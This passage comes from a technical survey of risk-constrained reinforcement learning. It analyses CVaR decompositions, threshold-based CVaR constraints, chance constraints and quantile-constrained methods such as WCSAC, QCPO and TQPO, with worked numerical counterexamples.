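A distributional critic learns the distribution of cost-to-go, and in each state the standard method picks the action whose distribution has the lowest CVaR. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, showed that this method can converge to a policy that is optimal for neither whole-episode nor nested CVaR.

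The examples above show how each can fail. In the gambling problem with an unavoidable cost of 0, an agent using the method picks the certain cost of 4, which gives a whole-episode CVaR of 4 when 3 was available. Now suppose an agent can choose between a certain cost of 11 and a lottery that leads to one of the two start states with equal probability. The critic passes back full distributions, so it correctly gives the lottery a CVaR of 12.5, and the agent takes the certain cost of 11. An agent using nested risk would value the lottery at 10 and choose it.

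Lim and Malik propose a modified distributional Bellman operator to address this problem. Their result concerns agents that optimise CVaR itself, whereas WCSAC's actor weighs CVaR against reward. But WCSAC's actor also compares actions by their CVaR from the current state, with the same α in every state, so it cannot account for a state being reached mostly or only in episodes from the tail of the cost distribution.

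### Splitting the tail between states

Each state has a correct tail fraction, at least for a fixed policy. In the example with two start states, the worst half of all episodes contains a quarter of the episodes from state 1 (those with a cost of 20) and three quarters of those from state 2. CVaR is 20 for state 1 at α = 0.25 and 10 for state 2 at α = 0.75. A quarter of the episodes in the overall tail come from state 1 and the rest from state 2, so the overall CVaR is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 10 = 12.5.

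The general rule, the CVaR decomposition, is due to Pflug and Pichler. For costs it reads

CVaR_α(C) = max over ξ of Σ p(s′) ξ(s′) CVaR_{αξ(s′)}(C | s′)

where p(s′) is the probability of state s′, and the weights ξ(s′) lie between 0 and 1/α and average to 1. Each state gets its own tail fraction αξ(s′), and the maximum finds the split that captures the worst outcomes. (Setting every weight to 1 gives the average of the conditional CVaRs, which is another proof that this average cannot exceed the overall CVaR.)

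*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) turned the decomposition into an algorithm. The algorithm adds the current tail fraction to the state and works backwards, choosing the best action for each pair of state and fraction. The fraction always lies between 0 and 1, so it is easy to divide into a grid, whereas accumulated cost has no natural upper limit. The method was also meant to give policies for every α from a single computation. Later papers built on it, and one group applied it to motion planning for automated vehicles.

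Hau and colleagues showed in 2023 that it can fail. Their counterexample has two equally likely start states and α = 0.5. They state it for rewards, and subtracting each reward from 100 turns it into costs. In state 1 the agent chooses between a certain cost of 100 and a gamble that costs 150 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. State 2 always costs 90. If y is the tail fraction for state 1, the fraction for state 2 is 1 − y, and the expression inside the maximum takes these values:

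| Tail fraction y for state 1 | Certain cost | Gamble | Lower of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 94 | 114 | 94 |
| 0.6 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 60 | 60 |

For a fixed policy, the CVaR is the highest value in its column over all y, which is 100 for the certain cost and 114 for the gamble. The lowest achievable CVaR is therefore 100. The algorithm finds the better action at each y and then takes the maximum, which gives 96, a value no policy achieves. With a budget of 98, the algorithm's value would imply that the agent can meet the constraint when it can't.

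The algorithm performs the two operations in the wrong order. A policy must fix an action in state 1, and that action determines which outcomes form the tail, but the algorithm lets the action vary with each possible tail. A finer grid does not fix this, and the optimality theorems of Chow and colleagues are false as stated. The decomposition is still valid for evaluating a given policy that does not depend on the tail fraction, which may be why the error went unnoticed for years.

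Hau and colleagues also proved that a similar decomposition for VaR does work for choosing policies. The VaR of a cost is a minimum over ways of splitting the tail, and the agent also minimises, so the two steps can be done in either order. CVaR is a maximum over such splits, so the order can matter.

Godbout and Durand traced the CVaR failure to tail fractions that contradict the policy's choices. In the table, the algorithm's policy takes the certain cost when y is below 0.6 and gambles when y is above it. If the agent takes the certain cost at y = 0.6, the worst half of its episodes consists of every episode from state 1, so y should have been 1, where the policy gambles. If it gambles at 0.6 instead, the worst outcomes from state 1 are the 40% that cost 150, so y should have been 0.4, where the policy takes the certain cost. For finite problems and deterministic policies, they prove that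 the reported CVaR is correct exactly when some assignment of fractions avoids such contradictions. Otherwise the reported CVaR understates the risk, so a policy can appear to meet a safety constraint that it violates.

Godbout and Durand also show that a single policy that depends only on the state and the tail fraction can't be optimal for every α. In a small problem with three actions, a different action is best at each of α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, but the tail fraction at the decision is 0.5 in all three cases. The policy would therefore have to take three different actions for the same input. They recommend training a separate policy for each level of risk the designer cares about. Neither criticism applies to methods that record accumulated cost in the state, which the next section covers.

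### Converting the budget to discounted cost

Discounting adds a separate error. Yang and colleagues' conversion, which turns the budget of 25 into 2.5 at γ = 0.99, spreads cost evenly over the 1,000 steps. Real costs tend to come in clusters, for instance while a robot is stuck in a hazard. Yang and colleagues themselves note that the early part of an episode often has no cost at all. The discounted cost from the start of an episode then depends more on when the cluster happens than on its size:

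| Costs in the episode | Total C | Discounted from the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.025 on every step | 25 | 2.5 |
| 1 on each of the first 25 steps | 25 | 22.2 |
| 1 on each of 100 steps, from step 400 | 100 | 1.1 |
| 1 on each of 200 steps, from step 500 | 200 | 0.6 |

Discounting makes an episode exactly on budget appear to cost about nine times the budget, and makes one that costs eight times the budget appear safe. For a tail constraint, discounting also changes which episodes count as the worst. Suppose a tenth of episodes follow the second row of the table, a tenth follow the last, and the rest cost nothing. At α = 0.1, the discounted tail consists of the episodes with early clusters of cost. If training eliminates them, the discounted CVaR falls from 22.2 to 0.6, well below the limit of 2.5, but the CVaR of the undiscounted cost C is still 200.

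Yang and colleagues argue that the conversion is still approximately right, because their algorithm applies the limit from every state in the buffer and not only from the start. This is a good argument for mean cost. A cost of 1 at a late step adds 1 to the cost-to-go at that step, 0.99 at the step before, and so on, for a total of nearly 100, or 0.1 when averaged over 1,000 stored states. An episode with 25 such costs therefore averages 2.5, which equals the discounted budget, and one with eight times as many costs averages about 20, eight times the budget. Only costs in the first few hundred steps count for noticeably less.

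The argument does not hold for CVaR. Suppose a tenth of episodes contain the cluster of 100 costs from step 400 and the others cost nothing, so the CVaR of C at α = 0.1 is 100. Assume an exact critic and a buffer filled by the current policy. If nothing before step 400 indicates which episodes will have the cluster, every earlier state has the full tail risk. The CVaR then averages about 6.5 over the stored states, which exceeds the discounted budget of 2.5, so λ rises. If the layout shows from the first step whether an episode will have the cluster, only a tenth of the earlier states have any risk. The average is then about 1.0 and λ falls, even though the episodes have the same costs as in the first case.

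A discount factor closer to 1 reduces the distortion from timing. At γ = 0.999, the budget of 25 becomes 15.8, and a cost at the end of a 1,000-step episode keeps 37% of its weight, compared with 0.004% at γ = 0.99. But shrinking the critic's initial error a hundredfold then takes about 4,600 exact backups instead of 460, and the averaging problem remains. SL-SAC updates the multiplier using the recorded totals of complete episodes, which removes both errors from the comparison with the budget. Its actor still ranks actions by discounted cost-to-go from the current state.

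## Limiting whole-episode CVaR with a threshold variable

An algorithm can constrain the CVaR of an episode's total cost C by learning both the policy and the threshold ν in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. For a fixed ν, the formula turns the tail constraint into an expected-cost constraint on the excess (C − ν)⁺.

### Why the policy must know the cost so far

The excess (C − ν)⁺ is not a sum of step costs that depend only on the current state and action. A step cost of 20 adds nothing to the excess if the episode's cost so far is 20 below the threshold, but adds 20 if it has already reached the threshold.

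Suppose a delivery robot has a collision while leaving its depot in 10% of episodes, at a cost of 20. It reaches the same junction whether or not it collides. From there, the slow route has no reward or cost, and the fast route has a reward of 1 and a cost of 20. The limit is CVaR ≤ 25 at α = 0.1.

| Choice at the junction | Possible episode costs | CVaR | Mean reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always slow | 0, 20 | 20 | 0 |
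| Always fast | 20, 40 | 40 | 1 |
| Fast with probability 0.25 | 0, 20, 40 | 25 | 0.25 |
| Fast unless there was a collision | 20 | 20 | 0.9 |
| Fast, but only with probability 0.25 after a collision | 20, 40 | 25 | 0.925 |

A policy that sees only the junction can earn at most 0.25. One that also knows about the collision can earn 0.925.

Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* (another name for CVaR), showed that the agent doesn't need its full history. The current state, the time step and the cost so far are enough. An equivalent record is b, the amount of the threshold that is left. It starts at ν and falls by each step's cost. For fixed ν and λ, and ignoring discounting, the best achievable value satisfies an ordinary Bellman equation on the augmented state (s, b):

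V(s, b) = max over a of { r(s, a) + E[V(s′, b − c(s, a))] }

with V(s, b) = −(λ/α)(−b)⁺ at the end of the episode. In the example with ν = 20, the robot reaches the junction with b = 20 if it had no collision and b = 0 if it had one. The fast route ends the episode at b = 0 in the first case, for no penalty, and at b = −20 in the second, for a penalty of 200λ. After a collision, the fast route is therefore worth taking when λ is below 0.005. At exactly 0.005 the agent is indifferent, and the optimal policy randomises.

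*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) describes Bäuerle and Ott's result as showing that a deterministic policy is optimal under a CVaR constraint. A deterministic policy is optimal for minimising CVaR, but the table shows that under a CVaR constraint the best deterministic policy earns 0.9, which is not optimal.

The threshold search also avoids the flaw that Hau and colleagues found in splitting the tail between states. CVaR is a minimum over the threshold ν, and the agent also minimises its penalty, so the two minimisations can be done in either order.

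Tracking the running total makes the state larger. A table needs separate entries for every possible total, and a neural network must learn how the best action changes with b, including at values of b that rarely occur. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014) argue in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* that an earlier dynamic-programming method of this kind suits only short problems with few states.

Another difficulty is that the penalty is applied only when the episode ends. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) instead applies it at the steps that cause it. When the running total cost first exceeds the budget d, the reward is reduced by λ times the excess, and after that by λ times each further cost. These penalties add up to λ(C − d)⁺.

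Their constraint, which they label CVaR, is E[(C − d)⁺] ≤ κ for some small κ. It fixes the threshold at the budget instead of searching for it, so it guarantees only that CVaR ≤ d + κ/α. With d = 25, α = 0.05 and κ = 0.5, that bound is 35. The designer sets λ, not κ. Jiang and colleagues prove that each λ corresponds to some κ, which shrinks to zero as λ grows, but the κ for a given λ has to be measured.

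### Learning policy, threshold and multiplier together

Chow and colleagues (in a different paper from the one with the faulty tail-fraction algorithm) learn ν during training. In each round, their basic algorithm runs N episodes with the current policy and makes three updates. They minimise a cost, so the signs here are changed to suit a reward R, and θ stands for the policy's parameters:

ν ← ν − ζ_ν λ (1 − p/α)

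θ ← θ + ζ_θ · average of [R − (λ/α)(C − ν)⁺] ∇log P(episode)

λ ← λ + ζ_λ (ν + (1/α) · average of (C − ν)⁺ − d)

Here p is the share of episodes whose cost is at least ν, and the three ζ are step sizes. The algorithm doesn't need a model of the environment, because ∇log P(episode) equals the sum of ∇log π(a|s) over the episode's steps.

The first update moves the threshold towards VaR. If α = 0.05 and 8% of episodes reach ν, the bracketed term is 1 − 0.08/0.05 = −0.6, so ν rises. The second update favors actions from episodes with higher penalized reward. The third is the usual multiplier update, with the formula's value in place of mean cost. Because every ν gives an upper bound on CVaR, a badly placed threshold can only make the constraint too strict, apart from sampling noise.

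All three step sizes shrink over time, but at different rates. For example, the conditions are satisfied if the step sizes in round k are ζ_ν = k^−0.6 for the threshold, ζ_θ = k^−0.8 for the policy and ζ_λ = 1/k for the multiplier. After a million rounds, the multiplier's step size is about 1/16 of the policy's and 1/250 of the threshold's. The threshold can therefore settle as if the policy were fixed, and the policy can settle as if the multiplier were fixed.

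Chow and colleagues prove that this algorithm converges with probability 1 to a locally optimal policy. They assume finitely many states and actions, a maximum episode length, a policy that varies smoothly with its parameters, and at least one policy that satisfies the constraint with some margin. The resulting policy is locally optimal only among those the algorithm can represent. The basic version chooses actions from the ordinary state alone, so in the junction example it could earn at most 0.25. Convergence can also be slow because, as Tamar and colleagues point out, when an algorithm uses several timescales, the slowest one limits its overall speed.

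The actor-critic versions of the algorithm use the augmented state. Because b starts at ν, the critic's predictions for slightly higher and lower starting values of b show how the objective changes with the threshold, so the algorithm can update ν before the episode ends. With discounting, b becomes (b − c)/γ after each step, which expresses what remains of the threshold in the next step's units. The convergence proof for these versions requires a linear critic whose error vanishes and samples drawn from the discounted distribution of visited states. An agent doesn't collect such samples by simply following its policy, and Chow and colleagues leave a proof for ordinary data to future work.

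They tested the algorithms on a buyer who must buy an item within 20 steps. The price starts at 1, and at each step it doubles with probability 0.65 and otherwise halves. Each step of waiting costs 0.1. The discount factor is 0.95, and the limit is CVaR ≤ 3 at α = 0.05. Each algorithm used 500,000 sample episodes.

| Algorithm | Mean cost | CVaR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy gradient, no constraint | 1.18 | 4.46 |
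| Policy gradient, CVaR constraint | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Actor-critic, no constraint | 1.11 | 3.33 |
| Actor-critic, CVaR constraint | 1.34 | 2.21 |

The constrained policies met the limit but were more cautious than it required, which Chow and colleagues attribute to local optima. They suggest mixing a constrained policy with an unconstrained one until the mixture's CVaR reaches the limit. This works because CVaR changes continuously with the mixing probability. They cite convexity instead, but mixing can raise CVaR above the average of the two policies' CVaRs.

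The local optima may be worse than this suggests. With the published parameters, buying immediately costs 1, which beats every policy in the table on both measures. This calculation follows the text, which implies that the item's price is at most 5. The printed formula gives a price of at least 5, but then no policy could average below 3. Either training ended far from the optimum or the experiment used different parameters. The test also doesn't show the value of an augmented state, because the time step alone determines how much the buyer has spent on waiting.

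A second experiment maximises a user's clicks on advertisements over 15 steps, while requiring the worst 5% of users to average at least 0.12. With policy gradients, the constraint raised that average from 0.037 to 0.126 and lowered mean clicks from 0.396 to 0.287. But these numbers can't all be discounted click totals, which is how the paper defines them. Even after discounting, a single click is worth at least 0.98¹⁴ ≈ 0.75. If the worst 5% of users average more than zero, over 95% of users must click at least once, so the mean must exceed 0.7.

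### Gradients from the worst episodes

Tamar and colleagues estimate the gradient of CVaR without a slowly moving threshold. Their formula, written for cost, is

∇CVaR = E[∇log P(episode) · (C − VaR) | C ≥ VaR]

Tamar and colleagues' algorithm runs N episodes, sorts them by cost, takes the cost at the edge of the worst α fraction as VaR, and averages the product over the tail. It needs only one step size. With a finite sample, the VaR estimate is biased and so is the gradient, but the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Tamar and colleagues use this rate to prove that the algorithm converges to a local optimum of CVaR, and say that standard penalty methods extend the algorithm to constraints.

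Subtracting VaR is essential for CVaR, although in the corresponding formula for the mean, subtracting any constant from C leaves the result unchanged. When an episode leaves the tail, another that costs about VaR takes its place, so only the difference between their costs affects CVaR. Suppose an episode costs 50 with probability 0.04 and 20 otherwise, with α = 0.1. Raising that probability by 0.01 changes the cost from 20 to 50 in a tenth of the tail, so CVaR rises by 3. An estimator that averaged over the worst 10% without subtracting VaR would give a rise of 4.9. Tamar and colleagues show that this error can be arbitrarily large.

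The method estimates the gradient from a small fraction of its data. With α = 0.05, 50 episodes in a batch of 1,000 contribute to the gradient, and the other 950 only help to locate VaR. In a constrained problem, every episode still contributes to the reward term, but the cost gradient still comes from the tail episodes alone. *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*, a 2019 paper on supervised learning, compares the threshold formula to rejection sampling because it discards every example whose loss is below the threshold.

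Importance sampling reduces the waste by simulating bad episodes more often and weighting episodes to correct for it. If ice occurs in 1% of episodes and a simulator produces it in half of them, each icy episode gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each dry one a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. Tamar and colleagues report that importance sampling clearly improved results when they trained a risk-averse Tetris player. It is hard to know which conditions to oversample because the tail changes with the policy. *Exponential Adaptive Smoothing and Importance Sampling for Optimization of the Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) addresses this with a method that learns the sampling distribution alongside the decision being optimised. The method also smooths the kink in (C − ν)⁺.

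Each batch can also be used for several policy updates, although reuse adds no tail episodes to the batch. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) reuses batches this way while discouraging large changes in action probabilities. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Ying and colleagues (2022) combined PPO with a learned threshold and multiplier. They constrained the tail of the agent's own reward rather than a separate safety cost, and reported higher reward and more robustness to disturbances on simulated robots.

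Discarding the better episodes can also stop learning. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) calls this blindness to success. Suppose an agent maximises the CVaR of reward at α = 0.05. It fails in 90% of episodes, earning a reward of 0, and succeeds in the rest, earning 1. The worst 5% of episodes all have a reward of 0, which is also the VaR, so the gradient is zero and the agent learns nothing from its successes.

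A cost constraint can fail in the same way. If 90% of episodes cost 100 and the others cost nothing, VaR is 100 and no episode exceeds it. The multiplier keeps rising because CVaR is over budget, but the gradient it multiplies is zero. That gradient is correct, because a slightly higher share of zero-cost episodes would leave the worst 5% unchanged.

Greenberg and colleagues propose a two-part remedy. Training starts with α near 1, so the agent also learns from successful episodes, and α is gradually lowered to its target. Meanwhile, a sampler shifts the environment towards conditions that recently produced bad episodes, so the agent trains on hard cases while still learning from its successes in them. The sampler requires control over these conditions, which usually means using a simulator. The early policies are also less cautious than the final one, which matters if training itself must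 be safe.

### Optimized certainty equivalents

Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, extend the threshold formula to a family of risk measures. For a random cost X, an optimized certainty equivalent (OCE) has the form

ρ(X) = min over ν of { ν + E[g(X − ν)] }

where the designer chooses the function g, subject to some conditions. Setting g(u) = u⁺/α gives CVaR, and g(u) = u gives the mean. A weighted average of these two functions gives the same weighted average of the mean and CVaR. An exponential, g(u) = (e^{ku} − 1)/k, gives (1/k) log E[e^{kX}], which counts every outcome but gives large costs much more weight.

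Lee and colleagues define X as the cost of a single step rather than a whole episode. The step is drawn at random from the policy's steps, with weight (1 − γ)γᵗ on step t, so their CVaR constraint limits the average cost of the worst α fraction of steps. They present this as a strength because it captures the risk at each stage and, for very small α, reacts to rare harm late in an episode that discounting would otherwise hide. However, their experiments use α = 0.3, and if γ = 0.99, all steps after the 500th have a combined weight of only 0.7%.

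A per-step measure depends only on how often the policy visits each state and action, so, like the mean, it can't detect whether costs are spread across episodes or concentrated in a few. For example, one policy might incur 10 unit costs in every 1,000-step episode, while another incurs 100 in a tenth of its episodes and none in the rest. Ignoring discounting, 1% of steps have a cost under either policy, so the per-step CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.1 for both, but their whole-episode CVaRs are 10 and 100. When step costs are always 0 or 1, per-step CVaR is the mean divided by α, up to a maximum of 1, so limiting it is the same as limiting the mean.

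The mathematics is simpler in return, because for a fixed ν the constraint is an expected sum of modified step costs. The zero-gap theorem of Paternain and colleagues therefore applies if some policy stays strictly below the constraint's limit. To cover the search over ν, Lee and colleagues assume that such a policy exists for every ν in a range that includes the best one. Solving for the policy and multiplier at each ν, and then choosing the best ν, gives the same optimum as the original problem. With a neural-network policy, the remaining gap is proportional to the network's approximation error divided by 1 − γ.

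This duality result is partial because it exchanges the order of optimization only for the policy and the multiplier, with ν left outside. Whether the exchange works for all three is an open problem. The range of suitable thresholds is also unknown in practice, so the algorithm searches all thresholds, and without the assumption its solution is only approximate. Lee and colleagues say that methods based on episode totals, such as Chow and colleagues', lack a comparable result. But with an augmented state and a fixed ν, whole-episode CVaR is also an expected-cost constraint, so the same argument should extend to it.

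The algorithm is a wrapper around an existing reinforcement learning method, in this case PPO. It replaces the reward at each step with

r − λ [ν + (1/α)(v − ν)⁺ − d]

where v is the step's cost or speed and d is now a per-step limit. PPO updates the policy with ν and λ held fixed. The wrapper then collects eight episodes with the new policy and takes one gradient step on each of the two variables. The agent doesn't need to know its past costs, because the penalty depends only on the current step. Lee and colleagues prove convergence to a nearly stationary point, but the proof assumes a nearly optimal policy for every ν and λ, which a round of PPO updates need not provide.

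They tested the wrapper on Safety-Gymnasium with unconstrained PPO as the baseline. The navigation tasks gave these averages over the last ten episodes:

| Task | PPO cost | Constrained cost | PPO reward | Constrained reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Button | 150.8 | 0 | 24.3 | 2.6 |
| Circle | 206.7 | 0 | 60.2 | 39.2 |
| Goal | 45.1 | 0 | 21.9 | 13.6 |
| Push | 38.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

Zero cost is impressive, but it is weak evidence about CVaR because the step cost in these tasks is 0 or 1 and the limit is 0. The constraint therefore forbids every violation, exactly as a mean limit of 0 would. The duality theorem doesn't cover these runs either, because no policy can achieve a cost strictly below 0. Lee and colleagues note that other PPO-based methods have published nonzero costs on the benchmark, but a fair comparison would give those methods a budget of 0 as well. Every episode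 also began from the same state, and the only source of risk was small random noise in the actions. Even a policy that had a violation in one episode in ten would complete ten episodes without one 35% of the time.

The per-step measure makes more sense in the speed-limit tasks, where v is the robot's speed and the requirement applies to individual steps. There the learned threshold settled at the speed that the trained robot exceeded in about 30% of its steps, as it should for α = 0.3. This took up to 18 million training steps and careful tuning of the step sizes.

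### Compared with distributional critics

| Method | Risk it limits | Data | Stability | What the theory covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chow and colleagues | CVaR of total discounted cost | New data for each update | Three or four step sizes to tune | Local optimum in finite problems |
| Tamar and colleagues | CVaR of the episode total, as an objective | New episodes, mostly discarded | One step size, noisy at small α | Local optimum of CVaR |
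| Lee and colleagues | CVaR of a single step | New episodes for each update | Sensitive to two step sizes | Near-stationary point, given a good solver |
| WCSAC | CVaR of cost-to-go from stored states | Reuses old steps | Depends on the critic and the multiplier | Convergence of exact critic updates for a fixed policy |

WCSAC's main advantage is that it can reuse old steps. It is also less prone to blindness to success because it estimates CVaR separately for each action. In the example where 90% of episodes cost 100, the action that leads to a cost of 0 has a much lower CVaR than the others, so the actor can learn to prefer it while the overall CVaR stays flat.

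The threshold formula allows such reuse. If the agent stores the cost so far with each step, an algorithm can recompute b for any ν, and an ordinary critic can learn the expected excess from old data. Jiang and colleagues train a version of SAC on augmented states this way, with the threshold fixed at the budget.

A distributional critic can also estimate the excess directly. If Z is the predicted cost-to-go of an action, the action's expected penalty is (λ/α) E[(Z − b)⁺], provided the critic and the policy both take b as an input. At the junction, the fast route has Z = 20 for certain, so its excess is 0 when b = 20 and 20 when b = 0. WCSAC assigns the route a CVaR of 20 in both cases, so it can't make the robot slow down only after a collision.

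## Enforcing chance constraints

Some chance constraints need no estimate of the cost distribution. If an episode costs 1 when a catastrophe happens and 0 otherwise, the undiscounted mean cost is p, the probability of a catastrophe. The worst α fraction of episodes contains every catastrophe if p is below α, and only catastrophes if it is above, so

CVaR = min(1, p/α)

A mean limit of 0.01 and a CVaR limit of 0.1 at α = 0.1 both require p ≤ 0.01. An expected-cost method such as SAC-Lagrangian or CPO can therefore enforce the constraint, and a distributional critic adds nothing. The mean must be undiscounted, because discounting would give late catastrophes very little weight.

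### Unsafe steps and unsafe episodes

The cost must also count each bad episode only once. If the agent can enter and leave unsafe states, and every unsafe step costs 1, the mean cost is the expected number of unsafe steps. This number limits the probability of a bad episode through the union bound:

P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ Σₜ P(step t is unsafe)

Suppose an episode has 200 steps, each with a 0.1% chance of being unsafe. Adding these probabilities gives an upper bound of 20% on the chance that the episode contains an unsafe step. The bound is exact if every unsafe episode has only one unsafe step. If the steps are independent, the probability is 18%, and if the same 0.1% of episodes are unsafe from start to finish, it is 0.1%. A limit of 0.1% on each step therefore guarantees only that the episode's probability is at most 20%. To guarantee at most 1% this way, the designer has to keep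 the average probability per step at or below 0.005%.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* builds this calculation into the cost. If δ is the permitted probability of any unsafe step in a 200-step episode, an unsafe step costs 1 − δ/200 and a safe step costs −δ/200, so the total is the number of unsafe steps minus δ. Keeping the mean total at or below zero keeps the expected number of unsafe steps, and hence the probability of having any, within δ. With discounting, an exact guarantee requires the amount subtracted at each step to be smaller than δ divided by the number of steps, about 2,300 times smaller for a 1,000-step episode at γ = 0.99.

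The union bound is too strict when unsafe steps come in clusters. If a robot that enters a hazard always stays for 50 steps, the constraint limits the probability of entering to δ/50. A designer can avoid this by ending the episode at the first unsafe step, or by adding a flag to the state so that only the first unsafe step counts. The mean cost then equals p, the probability that an episode contains an unsafe step, but the agent gets less feedback.

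### Exceeding a budget

When cost accumulates, the unwanted event is C > d. An algorithm can charge a cost of 1 at the end of each episode that went over budget, provided the state includes the time step and the budget left, b. Let q(s, b) be the probability of ending over budget from state s. For a fixed policy, it satisfies

q(s, b) = E[q(s′, b − c(s, a))]

At the end of the episode, q is 1 if b is negative and 0 otherwise.

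The delivery robot has a collision costing 20 in 10% of episodes. In every episode, it then reaches a junction where the fast route earns 1 and costs 20. With a budget of d = 25, it arrives with b = 25 or b = 5 left, and the fast route exceeds the budget only in the second case. If the probability of exceeding the budget can be at most α = 0.05, the best policy takes the fast route whenever there was no collision and half the time after one, for a mean reward of 0.95. A policy that doesn't depend on b can take the fast route at most half the time, which limits its mean reward to 0.5.

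Lu and Yi (2026) use this recursion in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* for problems with finitely many states. They describe chance constraints as non-convex, which is true when the visit table covers only the ordinary states. But once the state includes b, the violation probability is an expected cost and so is linear in the visit table. Choosing at random between two policies that each meet a chance constraint therefore gives a policy that also meets it, which is not true of CVaR constraints.

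Their method samples next states for every state and action in a simulator. It then computes q pessimistically, rounding costs up and the budget down, and using the worst transition probabilities consistent with the samples. If the result is at most α, the policy meets the constraint with high probability. Up to constants and logarithms, the number of samples needed is

|S||A| · [1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²)]

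where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and ε is the acceptable loss of reward. The loss is relative to the best policy whose violation probability is at least ρ below the limit. The first term has the same form as in problems without a constraint, and Lu and Yi prove that no method can do substantially better. In principle, then, a chance constraint need not make learning much more data-hungry, although halving ρ quadruples the second term. The theorem assumes that each action has a limited number of possible next states and that a solver can find the best certified policy. Lu and Yi don't claim that such a solver would be fast.

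### Why violations are hard to learn from

A neural-network policy has to learn from sampled episodes, and the indicator shows only whether each episode exceeded the budget. If the budget is 25 and every episode has a cost of 200 at the start of training, reducing the cost to 100 leaves the indicator unchanged, so the gradient gives no direction for improvement.

The signal also gets weaker as the policy becomes safer. When the violation probability p is 0.02, a batch of 100 episodes contains two violations on average, and 13% of batches contain none. Tangri and Calliess show that the relative variance of the probability estimated from N episodes, and of its gradient, is proportional to 1/(pN). A policy with a tenth of the violations therefore needs ten times as many episodes for the same relative accuracy.

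Requiring every step to stay in a safe set causes a similar problem. In *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022) derived what they believe are the first explicit gradients for the probability that every step is safe. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the resulting update is non-zero only for episodes in which every step was safe. If each of 100 steps is safe with independent probability 0.95, only 0.6% of episodes qualify. Learning from the unsafe episodes instead does not help much in this example, because almost every episode then gets the same penalty and the contributions nearly cancel.

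### Quantile-constrained reinforcement learning

A limit on VaR is equivalent to the chance constraint, but VaR can fall even when the violation probability doesn't change. If the cost of every episode drops from 200 to 100 and the threshold d is below 100, the violation probability stays at 1 but VaR halves. In *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022) therefore replace a limit on P(C > d), which they call the outage probability, with a limit on the (1 − α)-quantile.

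The difficulty is that standard policy-gradient methods need an expected sum of step costs, and a quantile isn't one. Jung and colleagues approximate it. Let v(s) be the quantile of the cost-to-go from state s. Then

v(s) ≈ E[w · (c + γ v(s′))]

The weight w is larger for steps after which the total is more likely to equal v(s), and the weights average 1. Adding a cost of (w − 1)(c + γ v(s′)) to each step turns the approximate quantile into an expected sum. The derivation assumes that costs have a smooth distribution and that the state and action fully determine the next state.

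The extra cost depends on the policy, but each update treats it as fixed at its value under the previous policy. To justify this, Jung and colleagues assume that it changes by at most a constant times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies. This is much stronger than continuity, though they describe it as little more than that. For small changes in the policy, the divergence shrinks with the square of the change. Splitting one change into 100 equal steps therefore makes the divergences add up to only about a hundredth of the original, and finer splits bring the sum, and with it the bound on the total change in the extra cost, as close to zero as one likes. The assumption can therefore hold only if the extra cost doesn't depend on the policy.

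Suppose, for example, that a policy picks one of two actions with equal probability, and the later costs are exponentially distributed with a mean of 5 after the first action and 10 after the second. At α = 0.1 the quantile is 17.7. Raising the probability of the second action by 0.01 raises the quantile by 0.12, but the predicted rise is 0.28 when the extra cost is held fixed. The multiplier λ can compensate for such errors if they are the same in every state, but if they vary, the policy will be too cautious in some states and not cautious enough in others.

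The weights require the probability density in the tail, which Jung and colleagues model with the help of large-deviation theory. This theory describes how fast the probability of an extreme average falls as the number of terms grows, typically as exp(−n I(x)) for some rate function I. They can't derive I for discounted costs, so they assume a power law, which gives a Weibull tail:

P(cost > x) = exp(−(x/β)ᵏ)

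Neural networks learn the Weibull tail's parameters, k and β, for each state from the highest few estimated quantiles. For example, if the 90% quantile is 10 and the 99% quantile is 40, the fit gives k = 0.5, β = 1.9 and a 99.9% quantile of 90. A Gaussian tail corresponds to k = 2 and falls much faster. The Weibull form is more flexible, but the theory motivates it without guaranteeing that it fits, and it can't represent a separate cluster of disasters beyond the highest estimated quantile.

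The resulting algorithm, quantile constrained policy optimization (QCPO), is based on PPO. After each batch of episodes it does the following:

1. It updates the reward critic and a critic that predicts several quantiles of cost.
2. It fits the Weibull tail and computes the extra costs.
3. It updates the policy using the reward advantage minus λ times the quantile advantage.
4. It updates λ.

Jung and colleagues tested QCPO on three simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 15 and ten runs per setting. PPO with a Lagrangian constraint on the mean kept average cost near 15 but exceeded the budget in about 35% of episodes. QCPO kept the violation probability close to its targets of 10% and 20%. The Gaussian version of WCSAC met those targets only in the simplest task, where QCPO earned more reward. Jung and colleagues attribute WCSAC's failures to the Gaussian approximation, but WCSAC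 also limits CVaR instead of VaR and learns from old data, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. QCPO did well even in the two tasks with randomly placed goals, where the assumption of deterministic transitions does not hold.

Li, Ruan and Geng (2024), in *Tilted Quantile Gradient Updates for Quantile-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, criticise QCPO as too conservative because its quantile approximation is biased. Their method, TQPO, estimates the gradient by sampling. With F and f for the distribution function and density of cost, the exact formula is

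∇VaR = −∇F(VaR)/f(VaR)

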